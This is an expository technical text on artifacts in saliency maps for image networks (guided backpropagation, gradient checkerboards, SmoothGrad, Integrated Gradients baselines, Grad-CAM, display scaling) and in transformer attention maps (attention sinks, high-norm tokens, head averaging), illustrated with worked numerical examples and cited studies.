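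In a trained network, guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps reduce the image to an outline. Filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so flat patches drop out, and later layers remove more of the background. The result is a crisp drawing of the object, which looks as if the network had singled it out. The drawing shows which patches get through the convolutional layers, but it contains hardly any information about the class. Nie and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 images, switching between two random classes also changed gradient maps much more than the other two types.

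Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same insensitivity in a wider family of methods with altered backward rules, but for a different reason. Several of these methods multiply the signal by a table of non-negative numbers at each layer, and long products of such tables tend to give the same output pattern whatever the input. Suppose each layer sends 60 per cent of the relevance straight down and 40 per cent across to a neighbour. After five layers, relevance that started entirely on one side is split 50.016 to 49.984 in favour of that side. In one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Of the altered rules they tested, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance mix, avoided the problem.

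*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single explanation for both failures. According to the paper, many of these methods do well in tests that cover up parts of the image, so a good score on such a test does little to rule out either failure.

Convolutional networks often don't classify by shape, even when a saliency map makes it look as if they do. The map may only be reconstructing the input image. Sixt and colleagues cite work in which a network classified a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin as an elephant. One check is to redraw the map for an unrelated class. A reconstruction will stay where it is, whereas evidence for the original class should change. Adebayo and colleagues' randomised controls, from 2018, are another way to test for reconstruction.

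An experienced reader can often identify the saliency method from the pencil-drawing look of its maps, but nobody can tell by eye whether the outline affected the prediction.

### Grid and checkerboard texture

Convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it. One way is to move a filter two pixels at a time (a stride of two), so different pixels are multiplied by different weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with a blank 16 × 16 image and a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. With a stride of two, the filter covers each 2 × 2 block once, so the gradient of the summed output is +1 at three pixels of every block and −1 at the fourth. The gradient has this regular pattern even though the image is blank.

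The common networks ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain filters one pixel wide with a stride of two. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that three quarters of the input positions receive no gradient from such a filter. Max-pooling has a similar effect. If a window contains 5, 4, 4 and 4, the whole gradient goes to the 5, while average-pooling would give each position a quarter.

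*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the amount of fine detail in the gradient at each layer of ResNet50 and found a jump at every max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so training cannot be the source. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling greatly reduced the effect.

These artifacts form regular patterns because their cause is regular. A network that halves the image five times, from 224 pixels to 7, can leave patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels, always parallel to the edges of the image. Transformers that compute attention within small windows may produce a similar artifact. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine texture aligned with the windows was observed in gradient maps of one such network, Swin, but does not measure it.

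A real repeating texture, such as woven cloth or surgical mesh, can look like this artifact. Moving the image sideways by one pixel distinguishes them, because the texture moves with the image while the artifact stays fixed to the frame. Shifting the pixel grid exposes Gibbs ringing in MRI for the same reason. Of the six artifacts, this is the easiest to recognise by eye, at least until someone smooths or resizes the map.

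Muzellec and colleagues remove the pattern with FORGrad, a filter that deletes fine detail from the gradient. Researchers still use it; for example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) adds it to every gradient method in its comparison. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) objects that the filter uses the same cut-off for every image and can only remove detail.

Herdt and colleagues instead replaced the shrinking steps with smoother ones trained to imitate them. Accuracy hardly changed (76.05 per cent against 76.15 for ResNet50), and the maps became less noisy. But the smoother maps did worse on a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the score falls. They think the likely reason is that some pixels count for more in the original network because of where they fall on the grid. If so, the checkerboard correctly shows the network's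 sensitivity, and is an artifact only when someone reads it as a feature of the picture.

### Speckle and what averaging cures

Gradient maps often show bright dots scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives with respect to one pixel while changing an image too slightly for anyone to see. The derivatives fluctuated widely, even though the classification stayed correct.

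A small function shows how this can happen:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.02 sin(100x₁) + x₂

In the function f(x₁, x₂) = 0.02 sin(100x₁) + x₂, the first term never contributes more than 0.02, while raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output. But the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2 cos(100x₁), which is 2 at x₁ = 0 and about −2 at x₁ = 0.03. The derivative with respect to x₂ is always 1. A gradient map at (0, 0) therefore gives x₁ twice the weight of x₂, even though x₁ barely affects the output.

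SmoothGrad's averaging multiplies the derivative of a ripple of frequency k by exp(−k²σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.02, this factor is exp(−0.0002k²).

| Calculation at (0, 0) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Average of signed gradients | 0.27 | 1 |
| Average of absolute gradients | 1.27 | 1 |

Averaging the signed values ranks the two inputs sensibly because positive and negative fluctuations cancel. If a program takes absolute values first, they can't cancel, and the ranking is no longer sensible. Two programs that both offer "SmoothGrad" could therefore rank the same pixels differently.

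The amount of noise also affects the map. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) describe the method as two filters in sequence. Differentiation amplifies rapid changes in the output, and averaging then suppresses them. Frequency here means how quickly the output changes as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the pattern looks on the page. In the example, the combined effect is proportional to k × exp(−k²σ²/2), which is largest at k = 1/σ, so doubling the noise level σ halves the frequency k that the map emphasises most. Mehrpanah and colleagues show squared-gradient maps of the same ResNet-50 predictions changing markedly with the noise level, and they warn against picking the setting that produces the expected picture.

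Averaging leaves several problems untouched:

- It cannot restore importance where the function has gone flat, since every nearby gradient is close to zero as well.
- It does not remove Herdt and colleagues' checkerboard. The gradient in their example is the same for every image, so averaging over noisy copies returns exactly the same pattern.
- It adds some noise of its own. If a pixel is already black, half of the noisy copies make it darker than black, and the network has never seen such inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the share of noise from out-of-range samples as high as 12.6 per cent.
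- In vision transformers, averaging the raw gradient can leave other artifacts in place, which is why *DAVE* (2026) separates out part of the gradient before smoothing it.

A network that really depends on scattered pixels can produce a map that looks like speckle artifact. Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that speckle reflects such dependence, and later evidence makes this less likely without ruling it out. Muzellec and colleagues used gradients to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image, and gradients without their fine detail predicted almost as well as complete ones. Much of the fine detail therefore seems to add little, though this result doesn't show whether any particular dot matters.

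Speckle is easy to see, but its appearance doesn't show whether it is meaningful. A reader can test this by adding a little noise to the image, too little to affect the prediction, and drawing the map again. Dots caused by local fluctuations in the gradient should move, while a region the model depends on should stay bright.

### Blank regions in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients multiplies the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline value by the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input (*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, 2025). A pixel that equals its baseline therefore gets zero attribution, however steep the gradient.

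Suppose a model looks for dark skin lesions. Let x₁ be the brightness of a pixel in the lesion, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let x₂ be some other feature. The score is

f = 3(1 − x₁) + x₂

For a patient with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the score is 4, of which 3 comes from the darkness of the lesion. The gradient is −3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ everywhere, so each attribution is the input minus the baseline, multiplied by the gradient. The attribution for x₁ is (0 − 0) × (−3) = 0 with a black baseline and (0 − 1) × (−3) = 3 with a white one.

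| Baseline (x₁, x₂) | Score at baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Completeness holds in both rows, since each sum equals the patient's score minus the baseline score. This does not prevent the artifact, because the black baseline already contains the model's main evidence, so that evidence receives no attribution.

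Pixels that match the baseline can look like a region the model ignores, and in medicine the confusion could be serious. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin cancer images because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and the map would give almost no importance to the pixels that matter. Other methods have the same weakness even though they don't mention a baseline. For example, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that multiplying the gradient by the input amounts to using a baseline of zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that such a map could never highlight a black ball on a white background, and that the multiplication can also add edges from the photograph to a map that had none.

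A baseline of zeros can represent grey rather than black, because image software usually rescales pixel values before they enter the network. Herdt and colleagues apply their baseline after this step, so it corresponds to a grey image for their ImageNet models. The blank regions would then fall on mid-grey pixels, where few people would think to look for them.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. That advice would rule out the black baseline in the example, which scores 3. It helps less with a real network, which may give an entirely black image a low score for melanoma but still use dark pixels as evidence when they are surrounded by pale skin.

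Another remedy is to average over many baselines taken from the dataset, so that no single colour is automatically treated as unimportant. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows that this picks up black pixels that a black baseline misses. But the attributions are then relative to a typical image, and in a linear model like the one in the example, a pixel of exactly average brightness still gets zero. No baseline is correct for every purpose. Sarpong and Commey list several in common use, including all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

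The heatmap alone doesn't show whether a blank area is an artifact of the baseline, because the area looks like any other region with low attribution. If the blank area coincides with parts of the original image that are close to the baseline colour, there is good reason to suspect an artifact. Readers can check by redrawing the map with a very different baseline and seeing whether the area fills in.

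### Smooth blobs in Grad-CAM

In many image classifiers, Grad-CAM stretches a grid of only 7 × 7 cells over the image. If the image is 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.

The stretching usually blends neighbouring cells, so one active cell among inactive ones becomes a soft blob that fades to zero 32 pixels from its centre. A nodule five pixels wide and a shadow thirty pixels wide could produce the same blob. The position of whatever activated the cell is also uncertain. Sixt and colleagues note that on a grid this small, even a few ordinary filters cover most of the grid, so a cell may respond to something well outside its own square.

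In some networks the cells remain visible as square blocks. Nishankar and colleagues found these blocks in three transformers, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, with edges exactly where the cells meet. Swin-B's shifting attention windows seem unlikely to be the full explanation, because the other two models don't use the same shifting windows and showed the blocks at least as strongly.

Readers may take a smooth blob to mean that the model uses the whole object. They may also trust its location too much, since photographs tend to have a large object in the middle and a large blob will usually land on it. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on 1,000 images. Some maps scored a perfect 1.00 on whether their peak fell inside a box around the object, but only 51 to 60 per cent of their total value fell within the object's exact silhouette, compared with 18 per cent for a random map. On EfficientViT-B2,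 a network with a simplified form of attention, the figure for Grad-CAM was only 27 per cent, and its colour was often in the corners of the picture.

Grad-CAM also hides evidence because its last step drops negative values. Suppose one feature map with a weight of 1 supports "pneumonia", while another with a weight of −1 counts against it.

| Cell | Supporting feature | Opposing feature | Weighted sum | Shown on the map |
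|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper lung | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower lung | 1 | 6 | −5 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower lung holds the strongest evidence in the image, but in the saliency map it looks the same as the background. The only coloured cell marks a place where the evidence was nearly balanced.

Blobs are easy to recognise, particularly with the cell boundaries drawn in. Readers can check how far to trust one by covering small pieces of the area beneath it, one at a time, and seeing which change the score. If the model uses the whole area, many pieces should matter, and if it uses a small detail, only a few will. Evidence removed by the final step leaves no trace on the map, but readers can check for it by drawing the map without that step.

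### Display effects

Software has to turn a list of numbers into colours, and Smilkov and colleagues found that this step can greatly change the impression a map gives. It can produce artifacts in maps from any method.

Most programs scale each map separately so that its largest value gets the brightest colour, which hides differences in strength between maps. For example, when a model with two possible answers converts its score S into a probability p, the chain rule makes the gradient of the probability p(1 − p) times the gradient of the score. For an undecided model with p = 0.5, this factor is 0.25. For a very confident one with p = 0.99975, it is about 0.00025, a thousand times smaller. If the score gradients are the same in both cases, the two maps of the probability gradient look identical after scaling.

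| Pixel | Gradient of S | Map at p = 0.5 | Map at p = 0.99975 | Either map after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.002 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two heatmaps are identical. Each correctly ranks its own pixels, but someone who concluded that the probability was equally sensitive to pixel A in both cases would be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Scaling can also undermine comparisons between classes. Smilkov and colleagues scale the maps for two classes separately and then subtract one from the other, which weights a faint map as heavily as a strong one.

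Taking absolute values removes the sign of the gradient, so a pixel that raises the score gets the same colour as one that lowers it by the same amount. This can help when the sign depends on the background. A dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a bright ball on a dark background has a positive one, though both are evidence for "ball". Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs. The sign is useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in their dataset.

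Clipping caps the values of the few pixels whose gradients are far larger than the rest. Without it, those pixels use up the whole colour scale and the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile, which gives about 500 pixels the same top colour in a map of 224 × 224 pixels. A scanner label of 20 × 20 pixels covers only 400, so all of it could be clipped. Even if its gradients were a hundred times larger than any others in the X-ray, the label would then look no stronger than the brightest spots on the lung.

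The way a saliency map is drawn also affects how people judge it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed people Grad-CAM maps as solid masks, contour lines or heatmaps and asked whether each map lined up with the object in the photograph. People's answers depended on the format. They were more willing to accept maps that spilled over the object than maps that covered too little of it, and they favoured maps whose values were nearly all high or low. A designer can therefore make the same map more or less convincing without changing the calculation, but the results don't show which format helps people understand a model, because the study measured judgements of plausibility.

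These artifacts can make two maps look equally strong, opposition look like support, or several regions look equally important, all of which could be real features of the model's behaviour. Readers can check by redrawing the maps with signed values on one shared scale, without clipping, and reading the numbers off the colour bar. Inspecting the original images more closely cannot help, because maps whose values differ a thousandfold can produce identical images.

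## Known artifacts in attention maps

Software copies attention weights directly from the network, so they do not need to be estimated. Artifacts in attention maps arise later, when someone treats a large weight as evidence of importance or when software combines many tables of weights into one picture.

### Attention sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes an attention sink as a token that receives a very large share of attention but carries little relevant information. In large language models it is usually the first token, often a marker that opens every text and has no meaning. The survey reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the highest weight in 98 per cent of heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost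 80 per cent of the attention in a 405-billion-parameter Llama model fell on that token in a typical prompt.

The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight, even when nothing in the text is relevant to what it computes. But it can add almost nothing by giving most of the weight to a token with a very short value vector.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to the word "nodule", whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the output, and "nodule" contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The first token looks eight times as important as "nodule" on the attention map, although it contributes less than a sixth as much to the output.

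*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring this product instead of the weight alone. The correction also matters for ordinary words, because *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in the language model GPT-2, tokens with low weights can have much longer value vectors than tokens with high weights.

Weight times length still ignores direction, and vectors that point opposite ways cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include it:

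Contributionⱼ = weightⱼ × (length of vⱼ / length of output) × cos(angle between vⱼ and output)

The contributions of all the tokens sum to one, and some can be negative. If the remaining weight of 0.1 in the example goes to the word "no", whose value vector has length 2 and points the opposite way from the other two, the output has length 0.08 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.38.

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length | Contribution |
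|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| "nodule" | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.32 |
| "no" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.53 |

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by several such measures in four language models, deleted the highest or lowest ranked, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weights were the poorest guide to which tokens mattered. Multiplying the weights by length helped, and contributions were the best guide. The main comparison excludes sinks, because deleting one does so much damage that it would have distorted the scores.

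Individual heads show why a sink is useful. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the first token. In their example, the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites a head in Llama 2-7B that spreads its attention over computer code but puts nearly all of it on the first token when the input is a Wikipedia article.

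The attention weight on the first token depends little on which word it is. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it scores highly whatever the query is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the cause in one small model. On average, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position a weight of 0.563. When the researchers blanked out the first token's identity, 99.7 per cent of that weight remained. When they replaced the vector that marks the first position with the one that marks the second, only 3 per cent remained. Other models lack some of the components involved and still have sinks, so the detailed cause must vary between architectures.

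A sink appears as a bright vertical stripe on a full table of weights because nearly every later token puts weight on the same column. In Llama-2-7B, the stripe is absent from the first two layers, where tokens mostly attend to their neighbours, and strong in the deeper ones. Full stops and line breaks can produce further stripes. In the older language model BERT, the main sinks are the tokens that mark the start of the input and the boundary between segments, and they often receive more than half of a head's attention.

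An attention sink can look like a word that matters to the output. If a prompt begins with "Patient", a reader might take a bright first column to mean that the model is relying on that word. Readers can check by running unrelated texts through the model and looking at the same head. A sink will stay in its column, while weight that depends on content should move.

### Sinks in translation and image models

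Researchers often use attention to see which source words a translation model draws on for each translated word. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, tried this with Meta's translation model NLLB-200 on 1,000 English sentences and four African languages. At first they noticed heavy weights on the language tags, but a full count showed that the end-of-sentence token was the main sink.

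| Type of source token | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| End-of-sentence and other structural tokens | 78–87% |
| Punctuation | 2.5–3.4% |
| Language tags | 1.5–2.0% |
| Words | 9–17% |

They then deleted everything except the words and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. This raised a similarity score from 36.7 to 70.7 per cent, and they conclude that unfiltered maps underestimate the true figure by nearly half. But the score measures only how evenly attention is spread over the tokens. If one token in a sentence of 22 gets a weight of 0.8 and the others share the rest equally, the score is 0.27. Deleting that token raises the score to 1, although the model has not changed. Filtering makes the map easier to read, but a higher score does not make it more faithful.

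The patterns that Mutisya and Mugane report after filtering also need confirming. They compare languages by entropy, a measure of how spread out attention is, and give values between 6.5 and 6.9 bits. Their sentences average about 22 tokens, and the maximum entropy at that length, which occurs when attention is perfectly even, is about 4.5 bits. They also say that the language tag receives 40 to 45 per cent of attention, but their table contradicts this.

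Vision-language models also have sinks among the image patches. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, asked ten such models about small objects in large photographs. They counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least a hundred times the attention it would get if attention to the image were spread evenly across patches. In seven of the models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention to the image.

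The sinks seem to come from the language half of these models. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image network but have different language models, and sinks receive 2 per cent of the image attention in one and 24 per cent in the other. Zhang and colleagues found that a patch becomes a sink when its key vector points in the same direction as that of the text's sink. When they gave that key to eight random patches, those patches received 91 to 97 per cent of the image attention.

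They then removed the matching part of the sinks' keys. In four models, the brightest patch never lay on the object in question before the edit, but afterwards it did in 16 to 72 per cent of images, depending on the model. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The freed attention went back to the sink in the text and none went to the object, which became the brightest patch only because brighter ones had gone.

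### Bright patches in empty background

Image transformers that work without a language model can produce a similar pattern, in which a few isolated patches of plain background are the brightest part of the map. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that these patches, which became known as high-norm tokens, had far longer internal vectors than the rest. They proposed that a large network stores information about the whole image in patches that repeat what their neighbours show. They therefore trained networks with a few extra empty tokens, called registers, to hold this information instead.

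*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on the same model, DINOv2-G, and on several others. For each model, the researchers counted the longest 2 per cent of token vectors as high-norm. They trained one simple classifier to predict a patch's position in the image from its token's vector, and another to name the object in the image from a single token's vector.

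In DINOv2-G, high-norm tokens predicted their position correctly 7.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 per cent for normal tokens. They predicted the object correctly 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50.0 per cent for normal tokens. The vector at an empty patch therefore contains little information about that patch and much about the whole image, which supports the original explanation for this model.

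Other models gave different results:

| Model | Position: high-norm | Position: normal | Object: high-norm | Object: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 7.6% | 45.5% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 19.2% | 28.1% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 69.5% | 59.2% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.1% | 7.5% | 79.0% | 69.2% |
| Swin-S | 13.4% | 19.4% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| PVT-b2 | 100.0% | 37.8% | 63.5% | 69.3% |

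High-norm tokens in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M carry more information about the object than normal tokens do, but the normal tokens also contain little information about position. DINOv2-S has no real outliers, and its "high-norm" tokens are only the 2 per cent with the largest norms in an ordinary range. PVT-b2, which shrinks the image in stages, reverses the pattern of DINOv2-G. Its perfect score for position may not mean that the tokens encode position, since a classifier would also score 100 per cent if the high-norm tokens always occurred in the same place.

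Two more of the original claims were too broad. Darcet and colleagues had linked high-norm tokens to models with more than 300 million parameters, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in smaller models. OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the larger OpenCLIP-H. A bright patch on the attention map also need not be a high-norm token. In DINOv2-L, one patch dominated the attention map although its norm was ordinary. Darcet and colleagues had treated bright patches and high-norm tokens as the same because they nearly coincide in DINOv2-G.

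Registers cleaned up the maps of DINOv2-G, and versions of DINOv2 with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points better at classifying images. DINOv2 was the only model family tested that had been released both with and without registers. Su and colleagues point out that registers move the sink out of the image rather than eliminating it, so it no longer interferes with reading the map.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) achieved much the same result without retraining. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they found fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer that consistently produced the long vectors. They could put the bright patches wherever they liked by copying each neuron's highest activation to the chosen positions and setting its activations everywhere else to zero. They then added one blank token to the input and moved the activations there.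 The maps became about as clean as those of a model trained with registers, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

The bright patches look like evidence that the model uses the background, as it would if it had learned to rely on a scanner label in the corner of an X-ray. A real shortcut should be visible in the image, but these patches mostly fall where there is nothing to see, which suggests an artifact. It is stronger evidence of an artifact if the same positions light up whatever the image shows. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in attention maps examined while debugging a robot. The same few cells lit up in all three cameras and in every frame, and the twelve brightest cells received 31.9 per cent of the attention to images.

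Larchenko and colleagues traced the cells to the vectors that mark each patch's position. One of these vectors had a length of 313, against an average of 22. New registers did not take over from the outlying vectors by themselves, so the team copied those vectors into the registers partway through training and replaced the originals with the average of their neighbours. Afterwards the maps followed the gripper and the objects it reached for. The team say this made debugging easier, but they have no evidence that it made the robot more successful.

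### Averages over heads and layers

A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and few people want to look at them all. Baxevanakis and colleagues followed the common practice of averaging the heads in the last layer. Mutisya and Mugane averaged over 16 heads, 12 layers and every step of the translation.

Averaging attention maps across heads weights every head equally, however little it adds to the output. Suppose nine of ten heads add nothing to the output and put all their weight on the first token, while the tenth puts 0.9 on "nodule" and 0.1 on the first token. The averaged map shows 0.91 for the first token and only 0.09 for "nodule", even though the one head that contributes to the output attends mostly to "nodule".

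Very different computations can also have the same average. In the table below, each of model A's two heads retrieves a different word, while both of model B's heads blend the two words equally.

| | Weight on "left" | Weight on "lung" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, head 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model A, head 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B, head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B, head 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average for either model | 0.5 | 0.5 |

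An attention map averaged across heads can't support a claim about what any one head does. The remedy is to look at the heads separately, or at least to weight each by the size of its output.

Attention maps can also mislead because each layer mixes content between positions. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "lung" no longer represents only that word. Suppose that in layer 1 this position takes 0.6 of its new content from "left" and 0.4 from itself, and that in layer 2 the final token puts all its weight on this position. The layer 2 map highlights only "lung", but 60 per cent of what the final token received came from "left".

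Attention rollout multiplies the tables of successive layers, so it handles this example correctly, giving 0.6 to "left" and 0.4 to "lung", but it ignores the length and direction of the value vectors. Barbero and colleagues use a related calculation that sums the products of weights along every route from one token to another. They prove only that this sum, times a constant, is an upper limit on how strongly one token can affect another, and the proof ignores the token's effect on the weights themselves. A large product means that influence could have travelled by that route, but the actual influence may be much smaller.

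High-norm tokens are an extreme case of mixing, since the token for a patch of blank wall can hold a summary of the whole photograph. The first token in a language model is the opposite extreme. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so the first token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changed this by letting the first token attend to the entire prompt in one layer. The token then carried a summary of the prompt, and later layers attended less to it and more to the content tokens. An attention map labels each position with its original word or patch, even when the vector there holds information from elsewhere.

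### Different weights with the same output

Different attention weights can also produce the same output, even for a single head in a single layer. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. A reader would conclude from the first map that the head did not use the middle token, and from the second that it used only that token, but later layers receive the same number in both cases.

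In long texts, different sets of attention weights can normally produce the same output. If the value vectors have d components, the weights must satisfy d equations to produce a given output, plus one more to sum to one. With more than d + 1 tokens, there are more unknowns than equations, and because softmax weights are never exactly zero, they can be adjusted slightly without any becoming negative. A head with 64 components therefore has infinitely many sets of weights that give the same output for any text of more than 65 tokens.

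In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older type of text model. For many individual texts, they could also construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

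Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce alternative weights consistently across texts, and found it harder to keep the predictions unchanged. The original weights also worked better than the alternatives for guiding a simpler model, so they contained useful information. On some of the tasks, a model with fixed, equal weights did about as well as one with learned attention, so those tasks provide little evidence either way.

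The two papers disagree partly about what an explanation is. For people who read maps, the most important finding is the narrower one that a map can look different without the model behaving differently.

Later work has settled part of the dispute. Comparisons by Cunningham and Muça Cirone confirm that attention weights alone are a poor measure of what each token contributes. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives the critics a modern example. In four models, they replaced a map that highlighted the background with one that often highlighted the right object, and the answers hardly changed. When they also forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose by as much as 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve.

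Even a good measure of contribution describes only one attention layer. To find out whether the model's final answer depends on that contribution, researchers have to change the model or its input.

### Whether a sink is an artifact at all

By the definition used for saliency maps, a pattern is an artifact only relative to a claim about what it shows. A sink is an artifact if a reader takes it to mark the most important word in the text, but not if they take it as a record of the head's attention weights, which the network did compute. Whether the sink is useful to the model is a separate question, which researchers have tested in several ways.

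Ran-Milo proved that an attention sink can be unavoidable. In his task, one token in a sequence is a trigger. The model must output the average of the preceding content tokens at the trigger and zero everywhere else. If a head put substantial weight on ordinary tokens away from the trigger, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output near zero. But the head uses those same value vectors to compute the average at the trigger, so they can't all be close to zero. Away from the trigger, the head must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token, whose value can safely be zero.

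He also showed that a model can solve the task without a sink if ReLU replaces softmax, so that the weights no longer have to sum to one. The proof is exact but covers a single artificial task. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. The result does match the behaviour of the apostrophe head, which has to do nothing most of the time.

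Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also stop a deep network from blending its tokens until they become indistinguishable. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example replacing "greatest" with "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change stayed fairly contained with the opening marker in place, but when they removed the marker, attention became more diffuse and the change spread much further.

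Other evidence comes from damaging the sinks. Su and colleagues describe work on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks. Removing three of the 6,144 subnetworks made the sinks collapse, and the model began to produce repetitive, uninformative text. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the neurons behind high-norm tokens instead of moving their activity, accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. Both experiments also removed the unusually large activations that produce the sinks, so neither fully isolates the effect of the sinks themselves. But moving those activations to a blank token did no harm, which suggests that the image model needs them but that they can be anywhere in the picture or outside it.

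Many of the heads that attend strongly to a sink are nevertheless dispensable. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) pruned the heads that put the most weight on the first token. In Gemma-3-4B, at a pruning ratio of 12.5 per cent, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell from 64.8 to 64.1 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, at a ratio of 25 per cent, it fell from 67.3 to 63.1 per cent, and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because removing a head that is idle on most inputs changes little, while removing the token that lets many heads stay idle forces all of them to add something.

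A head with a high sink score may still be useful. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed heads one at a time from models that handle several kinds of media. Removing some heads improved performance, while removing others with similar sink scores clearly harmed it.

Whether a network needs sinks also depends on its design. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that these image generators can match a picture to its description without sinks, although suppressing them changes how the pictures look. Su and colleagues report that adding 1 to the denominator of softmax, which lets the weights sum to less than one, cut the first token's share of attention from 65 to 3.3 per cent. Language models seem to need a way for attention to add nothing, and with ordinary softmax a sink provides it.

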